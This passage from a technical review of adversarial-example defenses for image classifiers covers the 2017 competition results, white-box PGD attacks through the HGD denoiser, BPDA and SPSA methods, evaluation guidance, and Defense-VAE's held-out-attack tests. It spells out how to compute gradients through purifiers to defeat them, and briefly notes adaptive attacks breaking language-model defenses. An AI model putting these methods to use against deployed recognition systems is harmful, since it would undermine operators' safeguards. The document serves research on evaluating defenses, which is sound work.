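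Xie and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 32/255, twice the competition's maximum, so their figures are not comparable with the 11.8%. But they also ran the test on a ResNet-152 that had no purifier and that they had adversarially trained using PGD with perturbations of up to 16/255. It kept 43.1% accuracy. Training it took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs, far more computation than a denoiser needs.

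TSAIL's defense did much better than the second- and third-placed defenses against an attack its designers knew well. The team also won both attack tracks, using iterative FGSM with momentum. According to the official results reproduced in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), the team's untargeted attack fooled those two defenses on 43.2% and 43.9% of images, but TSAIL's on only 13.6%. No defense had a lower error rate against that attack.

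### The advantage of being unknown

The 18-point gap between TSAIL and the best baseline overstates how much more robust the winner was. The baseline was a publicly available Inception-ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training, and several leading teams included it among the models they attacked, so their attacks on it were effectively white-box. TSAIL's untargeted attack, for example, fooled it 93.0% of the time. TSAIL's own defense used the same kind of classifier, but behind a denoiser that no other team had.

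Much simpler changes to the input also closed most of the gap. The runner-up randomly resized and padded each image before passing it to an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, and averaged the predictions over 30 random variations. This raised the score from the baseline's 77.3% to 92.4% without additional training. The fourth-placed team passed images through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighborhood, and then through a group of adversarially trained classifiers.

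The fourth-placed team's tests, which Kurakin and colleagues include in their report, help explain why such a simple filter worked. Attacks computed on a group of four adversarially trained classifiers without the filter fooled the group 100% of the time, and adding the filter afterwards cut this to 39.4%. But against attacks computed on seven ordinary networks, the filter raised the same group's error rate from 28.8% to 35.0%. The filter helped when the attacker had tuned the images to these exact classifiers without accounting for the filter, but it did not remove adversarial noise in general.

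TSAIL's denoisers probably benefited from the same mismatch, but that was not their only advantage, since HGD had improved accuracy against attacks computed on networks unrelated to the classifier it protected. The competition results do not show how much each effect contributed, because no attacker had access to the denoisers.

### Two readings of the result

Kurakin and colleagues concluded that denoising can be effective in practice against attackers who do not know the defense, and cited TSAIL's entry as the demonstration. They thought that practical applications might achieve reasonable robustness in this setting. They also noted that earlier researchers had shown that defenses based on preprocessing fail when the attacker knows about them, and that the low worst-case scores suggested even the best entries remained vulnerable to anyone who found the right images. They considered a competition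 less conclusive than a mathematical proof, but a much better simulation of real security than a test run by the people who propose a defense.

In 2019, after their transfer attacks had fooled the winning defense, Dong and colleagues were harsher than the organizers, writing that current defenses "cannot be deployed in real-world applications". The two groups mostly disagree about which attackers to expect. The organizers based their conclusion on attacks that teams could write by October 2017, but a defense that never changes also has to face later ones. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, TSAIL's 2017 attack method fooled HGD 17.9% of the time, while GRA, a newer method that also relies on gradients, fooled it 73.6% of the time.

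Later competitions changed the rules that had favored a high average. One in 2018 adopted the strict criterion that Xie and colleagues used in their test. Their entry won with 50.6% against 48 attacks, and the third-placed defense scored 8.6%.

In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020) describe a separate contest that Kurakin also helped organize that year. They write that defending against the generic attacks of 2017 is "much simpler" than withstanding attacks designed for a specific model. Their rules let each attack query a defense up to 1,000 times per image and receive the label it returned. A defense's score was the median size, across images, of the smallest perturbation with which any of the five best attacks succeeded. A single attack that succeeds with small perturbations on most images is therefore enough to give a defense a low score.

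## White-box attacks through the guided denoiser (2018)

No attacker in the 2017 competition could compute gradients through the winning team's denoisers. In February 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind computed gradients through HGD and used them to cut its accuracy on ImageNet from 75% to zero. Athalye and Carlini got the same result in April, using the code and trained weights that Liao and colleagues had released. Both groups used PGD, which was already a standard attack.

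### One iteration of the attack

HGD is a U-net followed by a subtraction, so it is differentiable, and it always returns the same output for the same input. The end-to-end model f∘G is therefore a deeper network, and PGD runs on it as on any other. Some other purifiers are harder to differentiate because they contain an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or make random choices, so that a gradient from one run does not fit the next.

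The attack starts from a random point x₀ within ε of the photograph x. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The denoiser D estimates the noise in the current image and subtracts it, which gives u = xₖ − D(xₖ). The classifier scores u, and the attacker computes the loss J(u, y) for the true class y.
2. Backpropagation through the classifier gives g = ∇ᵤJ(u, y), which measures how the loss changes with the cleaned image.
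3. Backpropagation through the denoiser turns g into a gradient for the submitted image, h = g − J_Dᵀ·g, where J_D is the Jacobian of D.
4. The attacker moves every pixel value by α in the direction of h's sign, and the projection Π returns the image to the budget: xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(h)).

The two terms in step 3 come from HGD's subtraction. The first is the classifier's gradient, which passes through unchanged, and the second reflects how the denoiser's output responds to a change in the input. If the denoiser would remove a change completely, the terms cancel and the attacker gains nothing from making it. If the denoiser would not respond at all, the full gradient remains. PGD therefore favors changes that the denoiser misses or makes worse. An oblivious attacker never computes h, so it has no way to find them.

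To force a particular wrong class t, the attacker puts t in place of y and steps against the gradient instead of along it.

### Zero accuracy at small budgets

Uesato and colleagues tested HGD at ε = 2/255, with perturbations no larger than those it was trained to remove. They modified PGD, replacing its usual loss with a margin loss like the one in the C&W attack and its fixed-size steps with the Adam optimizer. HGD's accuracy was 75% on images made to fool the classifier alone, but fell to 0% when they ran PGD through both the denoiser and the classifier.

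Athalye and Carlini used PGD with the ordinary classification loss and ε = 4/255. Accuracy again fell to 0%, and when they picked target classes at random, the attack produced the chosen label 100% of the time. The targeted result is more telling because an untargeted attack on a photograph of a dog can succeed by getting the label of a similar breed, while a random target among 1,000 classes usually has nothing to do with the picture. Liao and colleagues had also tested HGD at 4/255, so Athalye and Carlini are not quite right to describe 4/255 as a stricter bound than the original papers considered.

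Uesato and colleagues write that their result echoes the 2014 finding that an autoencoder made digit classifiers easier to attack. The parallel is only partial. Their undefended ImageNet classifier also had 0% accuracy at 2/255, so the figures can't show whether HGD made attacks easier or harder. Finding out would require measuring the smallest successful perturbation with and without the denoiser, which neither group reported.

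### Obscurity

Uesato and colleagues wanted a name for the gap between how robust a model looks and how robust it is. Let the loss be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, let E denote the average over test images, and let a(x) be the image that an attack a makes from x. Then

true adversarial risk: L = E[ highest loss on any image within ε of x ]

measured adversarial risk: L̂(a) = E[ loss on a(x) ]

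obscurity to the attack a: L − L̂(a)

The true risk is usually impossible to compute, because that requires finding the worst image within the budget. Any attack gives a lower limit on the true risk, so the obscurity that researchers can report is normally a lower limit too.

HGD is an exception because its true risk is known. PGD found a misclassified version of every test image, so the true risk is 1, the highest possible value. The measured risk under the oblivious attack is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so the obscurity is exactly 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Nearly all of the measured risk was ordinary classification error, because HGD's accuracy on clean photographs was about 76% in the original paper.

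Obscurity depends on both the defense and the attack. HGD's obscurity is 0.75 to the oblivious attack and zero to PGD. Uesato and colleagues call a model transparent if some efficient attack finds most of its errors. HGD is transparent by that definition, which makes its weakness easy to measure but doesn't make the model more robust.

### Attacking the wrong model is not gradient masking

Many defenses of the period failed for a different reason, gradient masking. A defense masks gradients if it removes them, shrinks them to almost nothing or fills them with noise. A gradient attack on the complete defense then fails even though adversarial images exist nearby. HGD's gradients were usable, but Liao and colleagues had computed their attack gradients on the classifier without its denoiser.

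If a test attacked the wrong model, it is enough to run the same attack on the right one. Masked gradients require a different search method, such as SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which Uesato and colleagues turned into an attack. It measures the loss with a small random pattern added to the image and again with the same pattern subtracted from the original image, then compares the two losses. Averaging many such comparisons estimates the gradient without backpropagation, but takes much more computation.

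The table gives their results for five defenses. The earlier tests are the kinds of attack that the defenses' designers had used.

| Defense | Dataset and ε | Accuracy, earlier test | Accuracy, stronger attack | Obscurity | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | 0.75 | PGD through the denoiser |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | Under 10% | Over 0.65 | SPSA |
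| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | Under 1% | Over 0.35 | Gradient steps over many random resizings |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | 0.15 | SPSA |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | At most 47% | 0 or more | None found |

PixelDefend purifies an image through a long optimization, and gradients vanish when backpropagated through it. JPEG compression rounds values, which blocks gradients altogether. The JPEG defense had also been tested with images made for the bare classifier, so a single defense can have both problems. HGD has the highest obscurity in the table and took the least ingenuity to break.

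A gradient-free attack can also check for gradient masking. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise that it should almost always do worse than a gradient attack on the same model, because it uses less information. Adversarial training passed this check in Uesato's experiments. Accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. SPSA could not have done better than PGD against HGD, because PGD had already fooled the model on every image.

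The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) states that SPSA broke HGD and cites Uesato and colleagues, but they used PGD on HGD and SPSA on other defenses. This error could wrongly suggest that HGD hid its gradients. Dong and colleagues conceded in 2019 that HGD is not robust in the white-box setting, but they too grouped it with defenses that obscure gradients. The original HGD paper had criticized such defenses for making white-box attacks harder to construct while leaving models open to transferred ones. HGD instead has some resistance to transferred images and none to an attacker who has its weights.

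### Which attacker a defense should face

Nobody disputed the 0% accuracy figures, and Liao and colleagues had conceded in their footnote that their "white-box" attacks were oblivious. The two groups disagreed about whether that kind of test is worth running. Liao and colleagues had argued that white-box attacks are less likely in practical systems, so defenses against black-box attacks are more desirable. Athalye and Carlini replied that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful".

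Carlini's earlier work with Wagner included the oblivious attacker as an extremely weak opponent, to show that some defenses failed even against it. The 2018 reply adds that many earlier schemes already withstood such an attacker, and that any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place and try to get around it.

In support of Liao's position, companies often do keep model weights private, and an attacker without them has to rely on transfer or queries. Uesato and colleagues credited HGD with progress against black-box attacks in the same paper in which they reduced its accuracy to 0%. HGD still holds up against older transfer methods. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) reports that images made on Inception v3 alone fooled HGD 6.9% of the time with the diverse inputs method and 16.9% with the translation-invariant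 method. Targeted attacks succeed even less often. In *RaPA* (2025), which lists HGD among the strong defenses, two established methods produced the chosen label 0.1% and 0.8% of the time.

But Liao's black-box test was oblivious too. An attacker who knows about the denoiser could train a similar one and attack through that. Liao's team needed only 30,000 photographs and six GPUs to train theirs. Neither of the 2018 papers tried such an attack on HGD. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, PGD-style attacks computed through one diffusion purifier at ε = 4/255 transferred to others of the same family. These purifiers work differently, so the result may not hold for HGD, but it gives little reason to rely on keeping a denoiser's weights secret.

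Attackers may not need a private denoiser, because the strongest transfer attacks since 2019 fool HGD most of the time without using any purifier. The method in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) succeeded 69.0% of the time on average across nine defended settings, and did better against HGD than any attack it was compared with.

Kerckhoffs' principle, an older rule in security engineering, is that designers should assume the attacker knows how the system works. Carlini and colleagues apply it to defenses like these. They allow a defender to keep a small secret, such as a cryptographic key, if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker can't extract it through queries. A denoiser's weights meet these conditions poorly. Replacing them requires retraining, the new denoiser may share the old one's weaknesses, and an attacker who can query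 the system may be able to train a substitute.

The same guidance has a rule that favors HGD, since it counts an attack as breaking a defense only if the attack stays within the threat model the defense claims. The abstract of HGD's paper claims more robustness to white-box attacks, but a footnote narrows the term to oblivious attacks, in which the attacker is unaware of the defense. The 2018 results refute the abstract's claim as most readers would understand it, but not the narrower claim. Carlini and colleagues, however, see no justification for studying oblivious attackers and call resistance to them an "absolute bare-minimum". Two of Carlini's coauthors, Kurakin and Goodfellow, had cited HGD's victory a year earlier as evidence that denoising can work against such attackers.

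Athalye and Carlini have the stronger argument, though it is incomplete. They claim that defenses which fail against white-box attacks also tend to fail against black-box ones, but they base this on experience with other defenses rather than a black-box test of HGD. HGD offers some protection to someone who expects only reused adversarial images or old attack programs. Its original tests can't support a stronger claim, even for the black-box setting that Liao and colleagues considered more important.

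### Evaluation practice after 2018

The 2019 guidance from Carlini and colleagues includes a checklist, and several items would have raised doubts about HGD from its published figures alone. As the attack budget grows, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing, which is 0.1% for 1,000 classes. HGD's accuracy on attacks made with Inception v3 fell only from 75.2% to 69.2% when the budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, a sign that the attack was weak. Carlini and colleagues also warn against testing only with attacks that the designers used in training, as Liao and colleagues had done. They call for end-to-end attacks with access to the full defense, which would have shown whether HGD worked. They add that a useless defense could still pass every item, so nobody should follow the list mechanically.

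More researchers began testing their defenses with adaptive attacks, which are built for the specific defense. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of new defenses whose designers tested them this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still broke all thirteen of the recent defenses they examined. Many of the designers had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. The paper's first recommendation addresses what went wrong with HGD. If the whole defense is differentiable, researchers should attack all of it, including any preprocessing. Tramèr and colleagues also conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

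The most popular tool since then has nonetheless been an automated one, AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, three that use gradients and one, Square Attack, that does not. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a response to the 2019 advice, since it checks its own convergence and covers different kinds of attack. For purifiers, however, the fixed settings can give misleading results. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion purifiers. Its own diffusion tests use 200 steps of PGD with exact gradients, averaged over 20 random runs of the purifier, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). Computing exact gradients takes a lot of memory through a long chain of denoising steps, though not through HGD's single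 pass. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) provides a way to reduce the memory needed.

When a defense has no usable gradients, attackers often use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the real defense in the forward pass, but in the backward pass they replace the step that lacks a usable gradient with a smooth approximation, often a function that returns its input unchanged. In 2018, Athalye and Carlini used BPDA on Pixel Deflection, a defense that replaces random pixels with their neighbors, and also reduced its accuracy to 0%. *PurSAMERE* (2026) tests its purifier with BPDA under fixed, known randomness and with a "gray-box" attack, which targets only the classifier and is therefore the same as the oblivious test.

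The gap between the two kinds of test is still large. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) measured it on images of web-shop pages given to AI agents. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know the defense and 8.3% when the attack took it into account. With added random noise, accuracy was 39.6% and 12.1%, respectively. The test used 60 pages, so each number is uncertain by several points or more, but the drops are much larger than that.

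Some new purifiers are still given only the weaker test. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) used AutoAttack on a ResNet-50 and then purified the resulting images, without differentiating through the purifier, though it labels the test as non-adaptive. *Learning to Verify* (2026), which concerns detectors, calls for attacking each detector directly, verifying that the images respect the perturbation limit, and reporting how often the attack succeeds, so that the defense gets no credit for a weak attack. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), designers of defenses for language models have also relied on weak tests. Its adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, whose designers had reported success rates near zero.

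### HGD in later surveys

Not all later surveys reported the break. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (October 2018), which appeared six months after Athalye and Carlini's note, described HGD as a way to make a model "immune against white-box and black-box adversarial attacks". The 2019 review that named the wrong attack correctly reported that HGD had failed.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, from March 2025, repeats HGD's original claims and cites neither of the 2018 papers that reduced HGD's accuracy to 0%. It gives HGD's best performance as 72.2% on ImageNet, a figure from Liao and colleagues' oblivious tests with Inception v4. Its table also lists PGD among the attacks that HGD covers, citing Mądry and colleagues, although Liao and colleagues never tested HGD against that attack. The error probably arose because the HGD paper uses "PGD" to mean the pixel-guided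 denoiser.

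## Defense-VAE and the problem of attacks not seen in training (2018)

HGD was trained on a single family of attacks, and merely blurring the gradient in FGSM raised its failure rate several-fold. An obvious remedy is to train a purifier on more kinds of attack. In 2018, Li and Ji, at Georgia State University, trained Defense-VAE on three. They also left each attack out of training in turn, and when they left out C&W, accuracy against it fell by roughly half or more.

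### A bottleneck with noise in it

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder whose compressed version of the image, the code z, is partly random. The first half of the network, the encoder, outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code, and the code is a random draw from those normal distributions. The second half, the decoder, turns the code back into an image. Training minimizes

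L_VAE = −E[log p(x|z)] + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is high when the decoder gives the original image a low probability. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution q(z|x) is from a fixed distribution p(z), usually a standard normal in every coordinate. In that case it works out to

KL = ½ · Σᵢ ( μᵢ² + σᵢ² − log σᵢ² − 1 )

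This is zero only if every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, but such a code would contain no information about the image. Training therefore favors codes that keep only what most improves the reconstruction. Because of the randomness, nearby codes also have to decode to similar images.

Defense-VAE makes one change. The encoder receives the attacked image x′, while the reconstruction term still refers to the clean original x:

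L_Defense-VAE = −E[log p(x|z)] + KL( q(z|x′) ‖ p(z) ), with z drawn from q(z|x′)

Except for its random code and divergence term, Defense-VAE uses the same method as Gu and Rigazio did in 2014. Both compress a 28 × 28 image into a code of 128 numbers, which is small enough to block most fine noise along with fine detail.

### Twelve attacked versions of each image

Li and Ji attacked every training image in 12 ways, using three attacks with four settings each. One attack was FGSM, with ε at 0.25, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4. Another was RAND-FGSM, with the same four budgets, which first moves each pixel by a small amount α up or down at random and then takes an FGSM step with the rest of the budget:

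x₁ = x + α · sign(Gaussian noise),  x′ = x₁ + (ε − α) · sign(∇J(x₁, y))

The third attack was C&W, with learning rates of 6, 8, 10 and 12. The learning rate sets the size of the optimizer's steps, not the size of the perturbation it looks for. These rates are very high. Li, Tian and colleagues (2019) used 0.2 for the same attack in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*. The large steps may explain why C&W did worse than one-step FGSM against three of the four undefended classifiers that Li and Ji tested on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. All four still labeled 8% to 19% of the C&W images correctly, while a well-tuned C&W attack usually brings that figure close to zero.

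They built three versions of the defense:

- Defense-VAE places the trained VAE in front of the original classifier.
- Defense-VAE-REC also retrains the classifier on the VAE's reconstructions.
- Defense-VAE-E2E fine-tunes the VAE and the classifier together, on the loss L_Defense-VAE + λ · J, where J is the classification loss and λ its weight.

In the jointly tuned version, the classification loss influences the purifier's training, as in the class-label-guided form of HGD, but the classifier's weights also change. Both retrained versions lose the practical advantage of leaving an existing classifier unchanged.

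### Accuracy against attacks on the classifier alone

Li and Ji mainly compared their method with Defense-GAN (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018). Defense-GAN trains a GAN's generator on clean images only. To purify an image, it uses gradient descent to search for a code from which the generator produces a close match, then gives that match to the classifier.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the three attacks and over four classifiers (three for CIFAR-10). CelebA contains face photographs, which the classifiers labeled as male or female.

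| | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, clean images | 85.0% | 98.1% | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| Classifier alone, attacked images | 10.3% | 7.6% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Defense-VAE | 79.2% | 94.9% | 91.6% | 44.3% |
| Defense-VAE-REC | 84.5% | 96.1% | 93.8% | 48.8% |
| Defense-VAE-E2E | 86.3% | 97.6% | 94.4% | 50.4% |
| Defense-GAN | 82.6% | 97.4% | 87.4% | 41.0% |

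(For clean Fashion-MNIST images, the paper prints an average of 84.05% in one place and 85.05% in another. The four classifiers' separate figures support the higher one.)

On three of the datasets, the VAE recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, but all the attacks were oblivious. Even in the tests of the two retrained versions, the adversarial images appear to have been made to attack the original classifier, which was no longer in the pipeline.

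The jointly tuned version was more accurate on attacked Fashion-MNIST images than the original classifiers were on clean ones. Much of that gain came from a weak classifier, B, which labeled 71.6% of clean images correctly before the joint training and 77.9% of FGSM images correctly after it. The improvement could be due to more training on 12 versions of every image, or to label leaking, which may also have inflated one of HGD's scores.

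The tables do not give the accuracy on clean images passed through the VAE. This matters most for CIFAR-10, where even the best version fell 28 points short of the unattacked classifiers. Some of the loss must come from the attacks, since FGSM at ε = 0.3 shifts each color value by almost a third of its range. APE-GAN, trained at a third of that strength, had kept about the same accuracy there (44.1%) with different classifiers. Blur from the VAE probably accounts for some of the rest. Of the three classifiers, the one with the lowest accuracy on clean photographs (61.8%) did best on attacked images passed through the VAE, which would be expected if the others relied on detail that the VAE removes.

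Li and Ji's black-box test used FGSM images made on a substitute network, which they trained on 150 test images labeled by the target classifier. On Fashion-MNIST, the bare classifiers were 26.5% accurate on these images and 10.6% accurate on FGSM images made on the classifiers themselves. With the VAE in front, accuracy was instead lower on the substitute's images, at 76.8% compared with 82.2%. The attack formula was the same, but the VAE had been trained on noise computed with the target's gradients, and noise from another network evidently differed slightly from it. Defense-GAN did much worse on the black-box test, with 49.1% accuracy.

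Defense-VAE's clearest advantage was speed. It purified 1,000 images in 9 seconds, while Defense-GAN took 442 seconds with its recommended settings of 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starting codes. *Defense-GAN* attributes the method's robustness to white-box attacks partly to this search, which is harder to differentiate than a single pass through a VAE. But when Li and colleagues used BPDA to get around the search, Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST dropped to 44.0% under PGD and 36.5% under C&W.

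### Leaving one attack out

Li and Ji expected people to invent new attacks once any purifier was in use. To simulate this, they trained Defense-VAE on two of their three attacks and tested it on the third. The experiment used Fashion-MNIST and, judging by the matching figures, probably the version with a retrained classifier. When they left out C&W, they also tried adding DeepFool to the training set.

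| Tested on | Classifier | Trained on all three attacks | Trained on the other two | Trained on the other two and DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | A | 89.0% | 87.3% | |
| FGSM | B | 74.4% | 73.4% | |
| FGSM | C | 89.7% | 88.0% | |
| FGSM | D | 87.1% | 86.5% | |
| RAND-FGSM | A | 88.9% | 87.3% | |
| RAND-FGSM | B | 73.9% | 73.6% | |
| RAND-FGSM | C | 89.4% | 88.2% | |
| RAND-FGSM | D | 87.2% | 86.7% | |
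| C&W | A | 87.0% | 43.5% | 85.1% |
| C&W | B | 73.7% | 34.5% | 71.6% |
| C&W | C | 87.5% | 44.5% | 85.2% |
| C&W | D | 86.2% | 30.8% | 84.7% |

Leaving FGSM or RAND-FGSM out of training lowered accuracy by less than two points. Li and Ji took this as a sign of robustness, but the two attacks are very similar. With ε = 0.3 and α = 0.05, RAND-FGSM uses five sixths of its perturbation budget on an ordinary FGSM step, so training a VAE on either attack exposes it to nearly the same noise as the other produces.

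With C&W left out, the training set contained no similar attack, and accuracy on C&W images fell by 39 to 55 points. The defense still outperformed the undefended classifiers, which scored 8% to 19% on these images, and kept 28% to 46% of the improvement it had achieved with C&W in the training set. Adding DeepFool, which like C&W searches for a change that is small in Euclidean distance, brought accuracy back to within about two points of the original figures.

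Li and Ji attribute the drop to C&W being much stronger than the other attacks and possibly having a very distinct pattern. The distinct pattern is the more convincing explanation, because their C&W images were hardly more effective than FGSM images against the undefended classifiers.

The retrained classifier, as well as the VAE, may be responsible for the poor result in the held-out test. With all three attacks in training, classifier D correctly classified 64.4% of purified C&W images before retraining and 86.2% after it. Much of its accuracy on C&W therefore came from retraining on the VAE's reconstructions of C&W images, and the held-out test left those images out of retraining.

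The experiment also can't rule out a less interesting explanation, that the VAE had learned to remove only heavy noise. The weakest FGSM setting in training was 0.25, and as Li and Ji describe the procedure, clean images served only as targets. Without C&W in training, the VAE might never have received an input close to clean. If the C&W changes were small, as they usually are, this could explain why the VAE failed on them and why DeepFool, which supplied lightly altered images, helped. Measuring the same VAE's accuracy on clean images would help settle the question. APE-GAN is some evidence against this explanation, because Shen and colleagues trained it only on FGSM at ε = 0.3 and it handled both clean digits and C&W-L2 images well.

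### Which attacks cover for which

A reimplementation of Defense-VAE fits the idea that the defense works better on unseen attacks when they are closely related to the training attacks. In *MAD-VAE*, Morlock and Wang (2020) trained their version on MNIST with the same three attacks and tested it on three others. It was 97.3% accurate on PGD and 96.3% on iterative FGSM with momentum, both of which are derived from FGSM. On the third attack, which changes single pixels, it was 98.5% accurate, but the undefended classifier scored 99.8% on the same images, so this result gives no evidence of defense. If anything, it shows that the VAE lowers accuracy on almost clean digits by roughly 1.3 points.

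Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPure*, repeated the held-out test with a newer kind of purifier, a continuous normalizing flow. It moves an attacked image x′ toward its original x in small steps. During training, the network receives a point on the straight line between them,

x_t = (1 − t) · x′ + t · x, with t between 0 and 1,

and learns to output the direction x − x′. This is the adversarial perturbation with its sign reversed, so FlowPure estimates noise much as HGD's U-net does, but applies the correction gradually. They trained separate purifiers on PGD and on C&W, then tested both on each attack. The last column shows DiffHammer, an attack computed through the purifier and the classifier together, on samples of 512 images.

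| Dataset | Purifier trained on | Clean images | PGD on the classifier | C&W on the classifier | DiffHammer through both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 96.0% | 92.2% | 91.5% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 96.0% | 87.3% | 94.4% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 80.8% | 52.9% | 66.7% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | C&W | 80.8% | 28.7% | 75.5% | 0.3% |

On CIFAR-10, testing a purifier on a different attack from the one used in training lowered accuracy by only a few points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the purifier trained on C&W was 75.5% accurate on C&W but only 28.7% on PGD. The purifier trained on PGD did better on C&W than on PGD itself. Collaert and colleagues suggest that a purifier learns a more general correction from PGD's larger, more widespread perturbations than from C&W's small, specialized ones.

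That is probably not the whole explanation, because Defense-VAE failed on C&W after training on FGSM, whose noise is also large and widespread. Collaert and colleagues, however, drew the training budget at random from zero upward, so their purifier also learned from nearly clean images. This difference fits the less interesting explanation of Defense-VAE's failure, although the networks and datasets differ too.

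Further tests gave no simple rule for predicting which unfamiliar attacks a purifier can handle. The FlowPure purifier trained on PGD worked against some unfamiliar attacks that limit the same distance, but less well against most attacks that limit a different one. The purifier trained on C&W showed roughly the opposite pattern. Still, a purifier can work against attacks that limit a different distance from those in its training. The best version of *AMRM-Pure*, a pretrained model fine-tuned on L∞ attacks, kept 73.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L2 attacks and 65.1% under L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the pixel changes. A defender has to test, because an attack's name doesn't show whether the training set already covers it.

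### Attacks through the VAE

In 2021, He and Singhal, in *Adversarial Defense Through High Frequency Loss Variational Autoencoder Decoder and Bayesian Update*, connected Defense-VAE to a classifier trained on its reconstructions and attacked the two as one network, a test that Li and Ji had left out. They used FGSM, iterative FGSM, PGD and C&W, and the combined network's accuracy dropped on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They present the results as graphs, without exact figures. They also don't mention averaging gradients over several random codes, which an attacker should do if the VAE draws a new code on each pass, so the drop may understate the weakness.

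Morlock and Wang used an attack from Jalal and colleagues that searches among codes instead of pixels. It looks for two codes, z and z′, that decode to similar images with different labels:

maximize the difference between f(Dec(z)) and f(Dec(z′)), with ‖Dec(z) − Dec(z′)‖₂ below a limit

where Dec is the decoder. The search is easier than one over pixels because there are far fewer numbers to adjust. Defense-VAE's accuracy on MNIST fell to 44.4%, or 33.5% if a digit counts only when the classifier gets it right at every setting of the attack.

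These figures somewhat exaggerate the damage. Moving between codes can turn one digit into another, and the classifier's "wrong" answer is then arguably right. Morlock and Wang show an altered digit, at an L2 distance of 3.8, that looks like a different number. They also designed three improved versions of Defense-VAE, with extra losses for correct classification and for keeping the codes of different digits apart. All three beat the original on every attack computed on the classifier alone but did worse on the attack through the codes, at 38.6% to 43.5%. The genuine class changes make that comparison uncertain too, but it is a reason not to choose between purifiers by their scores on oblivious attacks.

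*Noisy-Defense Variational Auto-Encoder (ND-VAE)* (Jalalinour and Rekabdar, 2023) introduced a successor that has done better. It combines Defense-VAE with a larger VAE design and is trained on noisy images. Serez, Cristani and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked ND-VAE through the whole pipeline with DeepFool and C&W, averaging gradients over up to 32 passes. ND-VAE generally resisted better than the other defenses, including adversarial training, when the task was recognizing 100 people's faces or sorting cars into four types. When the task was labeling faces as male or female, adversarial training was very strong and the purifiers performed about equally. Each result is based on 100 test images, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the noise from that of the larger network.

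### Why fitting known attacks falls short

The training of all these purifiers, from 2014 onward, has a common form. Let A be the set of attacks, let a(x; f) be the image that attack a makes from x using the gradients of f, and let d measure the error after cleaning, whether in pixels or inside the classifier. Training looks for the purifier G that minimizes

average over images x and attacks a in A of d( G(a(x; f)), x )

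Robustness at a budget ε depends instead on the true adversarial risk that Uesato and colleagues defined, which for the whole pipeline is

average over images x of the maximum of J( G(x + δ), y ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Training averages over a few attacked versions of each picture, 12 in the case of Defense-VAE, but robustness depends on the worst of all the allowed images. FGSM, for example, normally places its image at one corner of the cube of allowed images. For a 784-pixel picture, this cube has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, or about 10²³⁶.

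A purifier trained on a small share of the allowed images can still work on others, because networks regularly generalize from few examples. Defense-VAE cleaned test images it had never seen, but they came from the same attacks used in training. An attacker who searches for the image that maximizes the loss isn't sampling from that distribution. A purifier that fails on one allowed image in a million can have an average error close to zero, but the attacker needs to find only that one image.

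A purifier can fail in this way on attacks computed on the original classifier f by a method missing from the training attacks A. Training on more attacks can narrow this gap, as adding DeepFool did for C&W. The defender can make the attack images before training begins, because they depend only on f, which doesn't change while the purifier learns. But the defender has to think of the attack, or one close enough to it, before the attacker does.

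A training set made before G is trained also can't include attacks computed on f∘G, because the images a(x; f∘G) depend on G's weights. The defender could compute these images afterwards, add them to the set and train again, but this would produce a new purifier, G₂. The attacker would then compute a(x; f∘G₂) and look for any remaining weaknesses.

Adding attacks on f to the training set can still help if one of them happens to change something the others left unchanged, such as the third number in the three-number example from the 2014 results. But an attacker with 784 or more directions to search can concentrate on those that the training images don't cover.

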